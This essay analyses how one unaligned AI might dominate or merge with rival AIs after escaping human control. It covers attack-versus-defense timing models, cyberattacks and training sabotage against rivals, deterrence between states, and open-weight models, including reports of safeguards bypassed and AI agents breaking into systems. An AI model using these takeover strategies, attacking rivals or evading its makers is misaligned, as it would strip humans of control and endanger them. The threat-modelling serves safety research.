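AIs that could trust each other completely might merge. They could design a new AI whose goals combine theirs, check the design together, and give it all their chips, factories and robots. This would solve the problem of unreliable promises, because no separate parties would remain to break them. In Fearon's example, the two players would save the $40 they would otherwise spend on fighting. Each AI would presumably demand influence over the new one in proportion to its chance of winning a war.

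Whether the differences between AIs survive a merger depends on how the merged AI combines their goals. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staplers, each with linear values, and their bargaining power is 60 to 40. If the merged AI simply adds the two goals with those weights, it scores 0.6 for each unit of resources spent on paperclips and 0.4 for each unit spent on staplers, so it will make only paperclips. The stapler AI would foresee this and reject the deal. It could instead insist on fixed shares of resources, or on a goal that multiplies the two results. Maximizing x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, where x is the share of resources spent on paperclips, gives 60 percent to paperclips and 40 percent to staplers.

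Merging might be hard. The AIs would need to be sure that the new one had the agreed goals, which is the alignment problem that the pessimist expects people to fail to solve. They would also have to watch for sabotage by their partners. Early AIs may be unable to do this even if much smarter ones could, so AIs could go through a dangerous period of rivalry before they could merge.

Rival AIs could also grow more alike without a formal merger, by each adopting some of the others' goals. If an AI changes its goals to win better deals, as Miller and colleagues expect, its goals will depend partly on how others treat it.

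A merger would end the rivalry between AIs and every advantage people got from it. People could no longer play one AI against another, offer their help to the weaker side or count on an AI to oppose an attack on them for fear of being attacked next. If none of the original AIs cared about people, people would be no safer after the merger than if one AI had defeated the rest.

Having more AIs could still help people by making it more likely that at least one AI cared about them, unless similar training had made the AIs all alike. An AI that cared could demand people's safety as a condition of joining a deal or merger, and the others would lose almost nothing by agreeing.

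A merger could still preserve some value, because an aligned AI with a tenth of the bargaining power could keep about a tenth of the merged AI's resources for its goals. As with any guaranteed share, this is a gain only for people whose values aren't linear in resources. A merger would also end threats between the former rivals and could stop competition that might otherwise reduce the aligned share. A pessimist who cares mainly about value could therefore welcome a merger, even though it would leave a single AI in charge.

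This bargain requires several AIs of roughly similar strength, because an AI that was almost certain to defeat the others would have little reason to offer them a share.

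## What decides whether one AI can dominate the rest

Several AIs can share power only if the first dangerous one can't eliminate the others before they can resist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft models that contest. The model bears directly on premise 4 because it identifies what people would have to change to get several AIs in power instead of one.

### The lag-attack-defense model

The model has two AIs that develop in the same way, except that one starts later. Each goes through a takeoff, which ends when the AI is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defense. The leader then prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival. Once the rival's takeoff ends, it prepares a defense that would permanently protect it. The leader wins if its attack is ready before the rival's defense.

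The leader's attack is ready after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The rival's defense is ready after the lag plus the takeoff time plus the defense time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the leader wins if:

attack time < lag + defense time

A faster takeoff makes no difference by itself, since it speeds up both AIs equally. To dominate, the first AI needs a lead longer than the time it takes to prepare an attack minus the time it takes the second AI to prepare a defense. If an attack takes 30 days and a defense takes 3, the first AI needs a lead of more than 27 days. If a defense takes longer than an attack, any lead is enough.

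Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a normal distribution whose mean is the best guess and whose standard deviation reflects the uncertainty. The leader's margin is the lag plus the defense time minus the attack time. The table gives their two cases, in days, followed by two variations on the second.

| Case | Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Leader's margin | Chance that the leader wins |
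|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 57 ± 3.3 | almost 100% |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 ± 4.4 | 0.3% |
| Short lag, slow attack, twice the uncertainty | 15 ± 6 | 30 ± 6 | 3 ± 2 | −12 ± 8.7 | 8% |
| Short lag, slow attack, three times the uncertainty | 15 ± 9 | 30 ± 9 | 3 ± 3 | −12 ± 13.1 | 18% |

The standard deviation of the margin is the square root of the sum of the three squared standard deviations. With the long lag, that is √(3² + 1² + 1²), or 3.3 days, so the average margin is 17 standard deviations above zero. With the short lag, the average margin is about 2.8 standard deviations below zero, which leaves the leader a 0.3 percent chance. That figure assumes the lag and the attack time are known to within a few days. With more realistic uncertainty, the leader's chance should be much higher.

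Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also offer a method that needs less precision. The leader wins whenever the lag alone, or the defense time alone, is longer than the attack time. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months, attacks and defenses to take days, and defenses to take about half as long as attacks. This person gives a 90 percent chance that the lag is the longest of the three and a 2 percent chance that the defense time is, so the leader's chance of winning is at least 92 percent. In the other 8 percent of cases, the attack takes longest and either AI could win.

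The leading AI probably has the advantage, partly because of how cyberattacks work. Suppose a rival's software has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender can each find only one. The defender stops the attack only if both find the same flaw, which happens 1 percent of the time. If the defender repairs 95 of the flaws and the attacker finds ten of the original 100, there is still a 42 percent chance that at least one of the ten works. But a defender that finds almost every flaw is safe, so the advantage might pass to defenders once both sides can search very thoroughly.

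### Several rivals, and doubt about who leads

To dominate, an AI has to defeat all its rivals. If the leader has an independent 0.8 probability of beating each of five rivals, it beats them all 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of the time. But when it fails, few rivals are usually left. The most likely result, at 41 percent, is that exactly one rival survives, and the chance that three or more survive is only 6 percent.

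The results of attacks on different rivals might not be independent. If all five rivals have the same flaw, an attack that works on one works on the rest, and the leader's chance of beating all five could stay near 80 percent. AIs trained in similar ways may well have similar weaknesses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making AIs more varied, but point out that one alignment method might then not work on all of them.

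Attacking several rivals at once also divides the leader's effort. If this lowered its chance of beating each of the five from 80 to 60 percent, it would defeat them all only 8 percent of the time. A rival that is far behind adds much less protection. If the leader had an 80 percent chance against each of the five and a 99 percent chance against a sixth, adding the sixth would lower its overall chance only from 33 to 32 percent.

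An AI that could win an attack still has to decide whether to try. Let V be the value it puts on victory, N the value of sharing power without an attack, and F the value of attacking and failing. It gains by attacking if its chance of winning is greater than:

(N − F) / (V − F)

Suppose victory is worth 100, sharing power 60 and a failed attack 50. The leader attacks if its chance of winning is above 20 percent, so the 33 percent chance against five rivals is enough. If a failed attack is no worse than sharing power, any chance of winning is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that we should almost always expect the leader to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

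An AI may be less willing to attack if it doesn't know whether it is ahead. Suppose it would win 90 percent of the time if it were ahead and never if it were behind. If it thinks the two are equally likely, its estimated chance of winning falls to 45 percent. Attacking instead of defending might also leave it open to a rival that was ahead, which would be the worst outcome for it. In the model, both effects push an unsure AI toward defense, and more strongly as the number of rivals grows.

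This conclusion assumes that a finished defense lasts forever. If defenses wear out or rivals keep finding new ways around them, an unsure AI might strike first out of fear, like Fearon's gunslingers.

### What the model leaves out

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the two AIs in their model can't bargain. They defend this assumption with Fearon's reasons for war, since the leading AI could accept concessions and still attack afterward. They acknowledge that the leading AI might keep a bargain if it had a lot to gain from trade, which would make a world with several AIs more likely.

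The model also has only one round. If the leading AI instead had a 5 percent chance each year of defeating everyone else, the chance that several AIs were still in power after 50 years would be only 8 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would be 61 percent after 50 years but under 1 percent after 500. A lasting balance requires the yearly risk to keep falling, and surviving the first round is weak evidence that the risk will do so.

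In the model, the three times fully determine the outcome, and an AI's strength doesn't depend on how far ahead it is. But a six-month lead like the one in Bostrom's example could shorten the leader's attack and make the rival's defense useless, so the shape of the takeoff probably matters more than it does in the model.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that making an AI safe may slow its development. If so, aligned AIs would tend to lag behind, and the leading AI might eliminate the ones most likely to protect people, even if several others survived.

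### How a lead grows or shrinks

According to Millidge, the most important condition for an AI to become a singleton is that self-improvement is fast relative to the leader's head start. Suppose every AI's capability doubles at the same steady rate. An AI with a six-month lead is then twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, 64 times as capable if it doubles every month, and 67 million times if it doubles every week.

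Millidge tentatively doubts that an AI could improve itself very quickly. Training a successor to today's AIs usually takes three to six months, and they think far more slowly than the AI early theorists imagined, which would think at the speed of a computer chip and improve itself within hours. Chips and power plants take months or years to build. Each further improvement also seems to require a larger increase in resources than the last, so the leader might slow down while its rivals caught up. He is unsure about all of this, partly because an AI might learn new skills without retraining, as people do.

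The leader must also turn its intelligence into power before its rivals catch up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack would be the quickest way. The leader could delete a competitor's AI or slip small errors into its code that would quietly spoil its training. A biological attack on the competitor's staff might take weeks or months. Winning political power or buying up the world's chips would probably take longer than a lead of a few months would last.

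An AI could also dominate without a decisive attack if large AIs grow faster than small ones. Suppose two AIs hold 55 and 45 percent of all resources. Their shares stay the same if they grow at the same rate, but if the larger one doubles 11 times while the smaller one doubles 10 times, it ends up with 71 percent. At the same relative rates, it holds 96 percent after the smaller one's 44th doubling. Human empires and companies lose the advantages of size when their members start working against each other. Millidge thinks AIs might largely avoid this problem, because their parts could share goals and communicate much faster than people.

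He expects coalitions to hold back a leader that grows this way. In strategy games with several human players, the weaker ones notice who is pulling ahead and join forces. He thinks much the same thing kept any one European power from dominating the others in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Faster growth makes this harder. If strength adds up, five equal rivals can together match a leader up to five times as strong as any one of them, a lead of about 2.3 doublings. If the rivals were six months behind, they could match the leader only if capability doubled no faster than about every 2.6 months. Dividing the same chips among more rivals wouldn't help, since the coalition's strength depends on its total resources.

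Millidge thinks that if nobody gains a decisive advantage early, the likely result is a fairly stable group of a few powerful AIs. In the games he describes, though, the players usually end up in two evenly matched alliances that fight each other forever. That would count as multipolar, but people living among the AIs would be in constant danger.

An AI might dominate by controlling space, even if it never conquered its rivals on Earth. Millidge expects an AI that has settled a distant region to be very hard to drive out, so the first to send out self-copying probes could keep most of what they reach. One AI might therefore gain most of the universe by stopping its rivals from launching. It would have to keep doing so for thousands or perhaps millions of years, until its own colonies were secure. For someone whose values are linear in resources, that outcome would be almost the same as a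 singleton, because nearly all the resources are far away.

### Racing without hope of winning

Millidge points out that someone who expects a singleton to be bad has a reason to join the race to develop AI even without any hope of winning. A closer race leaves the winner with a smaller lead, and so less time to become unbeatable.

How much a shorter lag protects the rival depends on how large a lead the leader needs to win. In the long-lag case the leader needs only 3 days, so cutting the lag from 60 days to 30 changes nothing. In the slow-attack case it needs 27 days, so a lag of 15 days protects the rival. Small changes in the lag matter a lot when it is close to the lead needed. In the slow-attack case, the leader would win about 75 percent of the time with a lag of 30 days and about 25 percent of the time with a lag of 24.

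A pessimist doesn't know how long a lead an AI needs to dominate the rest. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from one day to a thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. The leader's chance of dominating is then 59 percent if its rivals lag by 60 days and 49 percent if they lag by 30. Halving the lag again would lower the chance by another 10 points. But if there is also an even chance that defenses take longer than attacks, so that any lead is enough, each halving lowers it by only 5 points. The argument that cybersecurity favors the leader is therefore also an argument against racing to close the gap.

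Halving the lag between the first and second developers is also hard. A developer in fifth place would have to overtake three others before it affected that lag, though it might add a little to the strength of a coalition. The leader might respond to competition by speeding up, which would leave the lag unchanged and give people less time to learn to control AI. Publishing a leading AI's weights could shorten the lag more than adding a competitor would, because everyone else could start from those weights.

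Ten percentage points is a substantial gain if the pessimist is right that several AIs are much better than one. But the gain must outweigh all the harms of racing, and it is possible only if the lag can be halved.

### How far apart the leaders are in late 2026

The leading developers are close by most public measures. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many capability tests into one index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 153.1 on November 18, 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it 23 days later with 155.1. Google's next record after OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.1 in April 2025, took seven months, although another Google model could have matched o3 sooner without setting a record. The scores are uncertain by about two points either way, so some changes of leader may be noise.

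Anthropic has since taken the lead. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on November 17 that GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various tests. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that continues into late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) attributes the change to the two companies speeding up at different times. OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI led in between but did not gain a permanent lead. This is modest evidence that when a technique gives one developer an advantage, others can acquire it before the advantage becomes permanent.

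Release dates are an imperfect guide to the lag between developers, because developers have stronger AIs that they haven't released. The lag between the strongest AIs inside each company matters more, but outsiders can't measure it. If it is around a month, the leader would dominate only if it could prepare an attack within a month plus the time its rival's defense took.

Even if the lag stays the same, the gap in capability could grow. An AI company first trains a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measures its errors as loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

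If two developers both improve at the new rate, a six-month lag produces a gap in loss of 0.078, up from 0.011 at the old rate. The lag would have to shrink to 26 days to keep the gap at 0.011. A developer that started level with its competitor but switched to the new rate six months later would fall behind by 0.067, about three years of progress at the old rate.

LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the acceleration has a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and unused computing power all at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, its steep curve is weak evidence of how fast anyone will improve next, and the gap between companies may even have shrunk. The timing fits both explanations, so we can't choose between them from these data alone.

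A gap in loss is also an uncertain guide to a gap in ability. After pretraining, an AI goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and learns from its successes. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which accompanied Anthropic's own loss figures, that loss doesn't measure this second stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a test of capability.

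Two broader measures of capability, Epoch's index and MCI, haven't shown the same break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR's tentative explanation is that AIs differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers. The frontier score on Epoch's index rose by about 13 points a year from April 2025 to March 2026, so a six-month lag meant trailing by roughly 6.5 points.

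The evidence therefore doesn't establish that a six-month lag is now seven times as dangerous, but it does give pessimists reason not to take much comfort from a short lag. If gains in pretraining start to produce equal gains in the ability to attack, a lead of a few weeks could be enough for one AI to dominate the rest.

### Protecting rivals without adding developers

The lag-attack-defense model suggests several measures that would make domination harder without giving advanced AI to anyone new, but they would protect weaker AIs from any leader, including an aligned one. Millidge notes a similar paradox in safety work generally, where precautions that stop a bad AI from harming people can also stop a good one from disarming bad competitors. A pessimist who gives the leader only a 10 percent chance of being aligned might accept this drawback.

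Engineers could find and repair flaws in a company's systems before its AI becomes powerful, instead of leaving the AI to build its own defenses afterward. Suppose the leading AI needs 30 days to attack, a rival is 15 days behind, and the rival needs 20 days to build a defense. The leader wins because the rival's defense would not be ready until day 35. If earlier repairs cut the defense time to 10 days, the defense is ready on day 25 and the rival survives. If the lag is longer than the attack time, even an AI that could build its defense instantly would be too late, so people would have to finish the work before the rival's takeoff ended. The same repairs would make it harder for an unaligned AI to seize power from people, so they are worthwhile whether or not the proposal is right.

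**Worse consequences for failure can deter an attack.** In the earlier example, the leader attacked if its chance of success was above 20 percent. If a failed attack were worth nothing to it, it would need a chance above 60 percent. Rivals could make failure worse by agreeing to cut off trade with any attacker, or by keeping hidden backups that could retaliate. Large gains from trade would help too, because an attacker would lose them. But the AIs would have to carry out the punishment even when doing so hurt them, and the attacker would have to believe they would.

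An AI that is unsure of its rivals' strength and puts its chance of winning at 45 percent would attack if it required only a 20 percent chance, but hold back if it required 60. Rivals' secrecy therefore deters best when a failed attack would badly harm the attacker. But Fearon's account of war suggests that secrecy can also make conflict more likely, because AIs that know little about each other may both overestimate their chances. Secrecy seems safer if the leading AI is cautious and more dangerous if it tends to overrate itself.

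AI companies have lately been sharing more about their progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing its loss figures shows competitors where it stands, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but he decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic then published its own figures. This openness may help people pace AI development together, but it could also make it easier for an AI to work out whether it is ahead of others.

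**Limits on resources.** Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine an attack that takes 100 days, a defense that takes 50 and a rival that lags the leader by 51. The leader wins by one day. If a chip shortage makes both the attack and the defense take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days while the lag and the defense together take 126, so the rival survives. A shortage can save the rival only if attacks take longer than defenses. If the attack took 50 days and the defense 100, the shortage would stretch them to 75 and 150, and the leader would still win. The limits also have to apply to everyone, because export controls that slowed only the weaker developers would lengthen the lag.

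An AI with bounded goals, which could get nearly everything it wanted while sharing power, would have little reason to risk an attack. Suppose it valued winning at 100 and a failed attack at 50. If it valued sharing power at 60, it would need a 20 percent chance of winning to justify an attack, but if it valued sharing power at 95, it would need a 90 percent chance. An AI that cared little about the distant future would also be more peaceful. In Fearon's formula for preventive war, the declining side attacks only if the left-hand side exceeds the right-hand side. If that side values next year half as much as this year, and a war costs it ten years' income, the left-hand side is at most 0.5 and the right-hand side is 2.5, so it doesn't attack.

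Pessimists doubt that developers can reliably give an AI these modest goals. An AI that had them might also grow more slowly than a patient AI with limitless goals, and lose its share of power over time. The leading AI's developer would also have to cooperate, and it might be the most reckless developer. Other companies could repair their own software or prepare to retaliate without the leader's help, so those measures are more practical.

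According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross each limit until they can monitor AIs well enough. Such limits could also reduce the leader's advantage, because others could catch up while it waited at a limit. This would appeal to people who expect to lose control of AI, because it would bring competitors closer together without speeding up progress.

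Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, however, so a company could stop at the limit and keep improving its AI in other ways. Lorica reports Anthropic's concerns that companies might rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and might use the wait to find better training methods. A leader that did so could come out of the pause with a larger lead. The idea also requires cooperation that pessimists may doubt, although less than an international halt would.

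### Deterrence between states

Governments could also try to stop one another from pulling ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that if any state aggressively tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, beginning with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

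Sabotage would affect the outcome mainly by changing the lag between the leading project and its rivals. If one country's project is three months ahead and an attack sets it back three months, its lead disappears. The threat alone might persuade the leader to slow down. But the proposal is meant to keep governments from dominating each other, and it may not do much against an AI that has escaped its makers, which could have copies on computers elsewhere. It could help the pessimist mainly before control is lost, when it might ensure that several AIs reach dangerous levels at about the same time.

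States can sabotage a project at the right moment only if they know how advanced it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the deterrence proposal allows. For example, an intelligence agency that tracked only pretraining would have seen almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3. A state that missed an advance like that would act too late, and one that saw a threat where there was none could start a war.

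*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence, which it considers a promising alternative to a race because each side would slow the other down. It expects deterrence to delay AI progress but thinks a permanent halt is unlikely, and it warns of military escalation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites researchers at RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who raise other doubts, about the risk of preventive attacks and the changes the plan would need to meet the usual conditions for deterrence.

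Defenders of the plan can reply that the danger of sabotage exists whether or not anyone endorses it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states wouldn't stand by while a rival gained a permanent advantage, and that stabilizing measures could turn their impulse to attack into steadier deterrence. This is a good reason to prepare for such a crisis, but it gives less reason to think the preparations would work, especially if power changed hands within weeks.

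Deterrence also conflicts with giving defense a head start. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable. But if foreign hackers can disable a data center, a hostile AI probably can too. Better security would protect weaker AIs from a leader even after people had lost control, whereas deterrence depends on governments that can still act. A pessimist who expects people to lose control soon should therefore put security first, even though governments would find it harder to deter each other.

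## Open weights: delay, variety and misuse

A single company can decide to publish a model's weights, so this may be the easiest way to spread advanced AI. Its value to a pessimist depends on how soon strong models come out and whether the AIs people build from them have different goals. A pessimist has to weigh that value against the harm people could do with the models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

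Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

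The delay grows between releases. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and it fell another 29 days behind by December 3 because nobody had released a better open model.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, puts the delay at about 4.4 months for the length of task a model can finish. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

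Open models trail further in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on short tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used different tests in October 2026, after Z.ai had released the stronger GLM-5.3.

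All these figures describe past delays. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that one could instead estimate how long the laggard will take to reach today's best score, which is harder. On Raschka's index, the best closed score rose from about 337 to 368 in 93 days. An open developer starting from 337 would need about three months to reach 368 at the same pace, and about six at half the pace. Closed developers may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true delay longer.

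In the lag-attack-defense model, the key variable is the leader's lead over its nearest rival. If the second-best closed developer is one month behind the leader and the best open model is three months behind, publishing the open model doesn't change the leader's one-month lead. Today's open releases therefore do little to stop the leader from dominating, unless its closed rivals fall back or drop out.

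If they did drop out, a leader whose rivals were 93 days behind would dominate about 66 percent of the time, on the earlier guess that the lead an AI needs could be anywhere from one day to a thousand. If a cyberattack is the quickest way to win, the delay in hacking ability might matter most, and that delay of six and a half months would raise the figure to about 76 percent.

### Why a copy is not an equal rival

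The leading company could shorten the lag much more by publishing its own best model. Others could then have the same AI within days, but they would need computers to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, or one with roughly three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, each running copy needs three terabytes of memory, or about ten of the largest AI chips. A government or cloud company could run thousands of copies, but a small laboratory might run only one or two.

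Smaller models spread more widely, but after a longer delay. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best AIs in August 2025.

Having fewer chips would also slow a rival's defense. Suppose the leader's attack takes 30 days to prepare, and a defense would take 3 days with the leader's chips. If the rival has the same model but a tenth of the chips, and the work divides evenly among copies, its defense takes 30 days. The leader then wins with any lead, whereas against a rival with equal chips it would need a lead of more than 27 days.

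The leader would also be building its next model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, not for the final training run, and a published model doesn't include the experiments that would lead to a better one.

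Epoch AI considers how a poorer developer might catch up. The developer could invent better methods, but richer companies can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The developer could also copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team did this with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, and came close to reproducing it within seven months. But a new training run might take another three months, and the leaders can also copy the poorer developers.

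The most promising way to make up for having less computing power is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Smaller distilled models do worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on a set of hard science questions, while models distilled from it scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could shrink a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold without closing it. If it made a developer four times as efficient, for example, the remaining gap would be two and a half times.

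Mozilla's figures are more favorable to open models, since the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.9 months. If the trends for open and closed models both continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because the United States restricts chip exports and China can't quickly make enough chips of its own. As AIs do more of the research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers, which could widen the gap.

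Companies can also stop publishing their weights. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote an essay in July 2024 arguing for open models, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed and release open versions "eventually". Companies would have the most reason to withhold a model that could give them a decisive advantage, so a pessimist who supports open weights is betting that they will publish even that one.

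### A million copies of one model

Running a million copies of an open model on different tasks adds little variety. One copy might work for a hospital and another for a bank, and they might compete fiercely for their owners. But these differences come from instructions, and a pessimist expects AIs to stop following instructions at some point. After that, the copies' goals depend mostly on their shared training. If that training gave them an unaligned goal, all million probably have it, and they may be able to cooperate easily.

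Users can also change the weights by training the model further. This could produce substantial differences between versions of the model, but most users want better skills or a different tone. A law firm that trains a model on contracts, for instance, has no reason to change what the model would do if it controlled vast resources.

Even a little training on a narrow task can sometimes change a model's behavior more broadly than the user intends. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the user wasn't told about. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time. If many users accidentally push their models in the same bad direction, their versions will differ from the original but not much from each other.

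Heavy training can change a model much more. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by using far more computing power to train its earlier model, Kimi K3, further on hundreds of kinds of task. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 percent on Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs, up from 55.95 percent for Kimi K3. Moonshot reported changes in skill, so we don't know how much the model's values changed. An outside group with enough chips to do the same would be close to a new developer and would add variety in much the same way.

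Even rare changes in goals could raise the chance that at least one version of an open model is aligned. As a rough calculation, suppose the original has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, and 1 percent of modified versions end up with new goals, each with its own 10 percent chance of being aligned. With a hundred modified versions, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 19 percent. With a thousand, it is about 67 percent. But if the original was unaligned, only about one version in a thousand would be aligned, so having many versions helps only if a tiny minority can protect people. The same process could create destroyers, and someone might train one on purpose.

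Distillation makes this worse by making models from different developers more alike. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Leading developers' models already have similar values, and training on each other's output could make them more similar. Distillation is one of the cheapest ways to shorten the lag, but it may reduce the variety that makes having several AIs worthwhile.

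Published weights are also little help to a developer that wants to build a substantially different AI from different data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open models and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

### What people can already do with open models

Released models can now carry out serious cyberattacks. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an independent experiment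 supports their findings.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser for Epoch AI. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before users receive it, so an attacker who understands the fix can briefly exploit the flaw. Acting as an unskilled hacker would, the researchers had the model build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, at about $1,000 each, and never refused. Including preparation, the whole project cost more than $100,000. The researchers reported another flaw the model found, and Mozilla fixed it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing.

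The best closed models were still well ahead of open ones last summer. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government institutes jointly tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most capable closed models. In 41 tests of attacking browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so in about 20. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder for all the models.

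Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed some hacking data before releasing its next model, K3.1 Pro. That might have reduced the model's hacking ability but still left it capable. Ament and colleagues noted that early test results suggested K3.1 Pro could be better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

Defenders benefit from these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

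Misuse could help defend against a later takeover attempt, since each attack gives companies a reason to fix flaws that a stronger AI might otherwise exploit. This helps only if companies fix flaws faster than new ones appear. Ament and colleagues take no position on whether open models favor attackers or defenders overall.

The evidence on biology is less direct. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models had overtaken PhD-level experts on some of its chemistry and biology tests by December 2025. This doesn't show that a novice could use a model's answers to do the laboratory work. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution, but wrote in the model's system card (a safety report) that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe harm. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International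 AI Safety Report 2026*, noted that several companies had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models could give novices such help.

Open models have since reached similar general ability. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. The difference is within the margin of error, and the index doesn't measure biology specifically. Still, if OpenAI's precaution was reasonable for GPT-5, it is hard to see why open models with similar general ability would need less protection.

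The argument that defenders will keep up seems weakest in biology. A software company can send out a fix within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes months.

### A release is permanent

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these options, because people can copy the files and run them on private computers. Neither the developer nor a later law can recall those copies.

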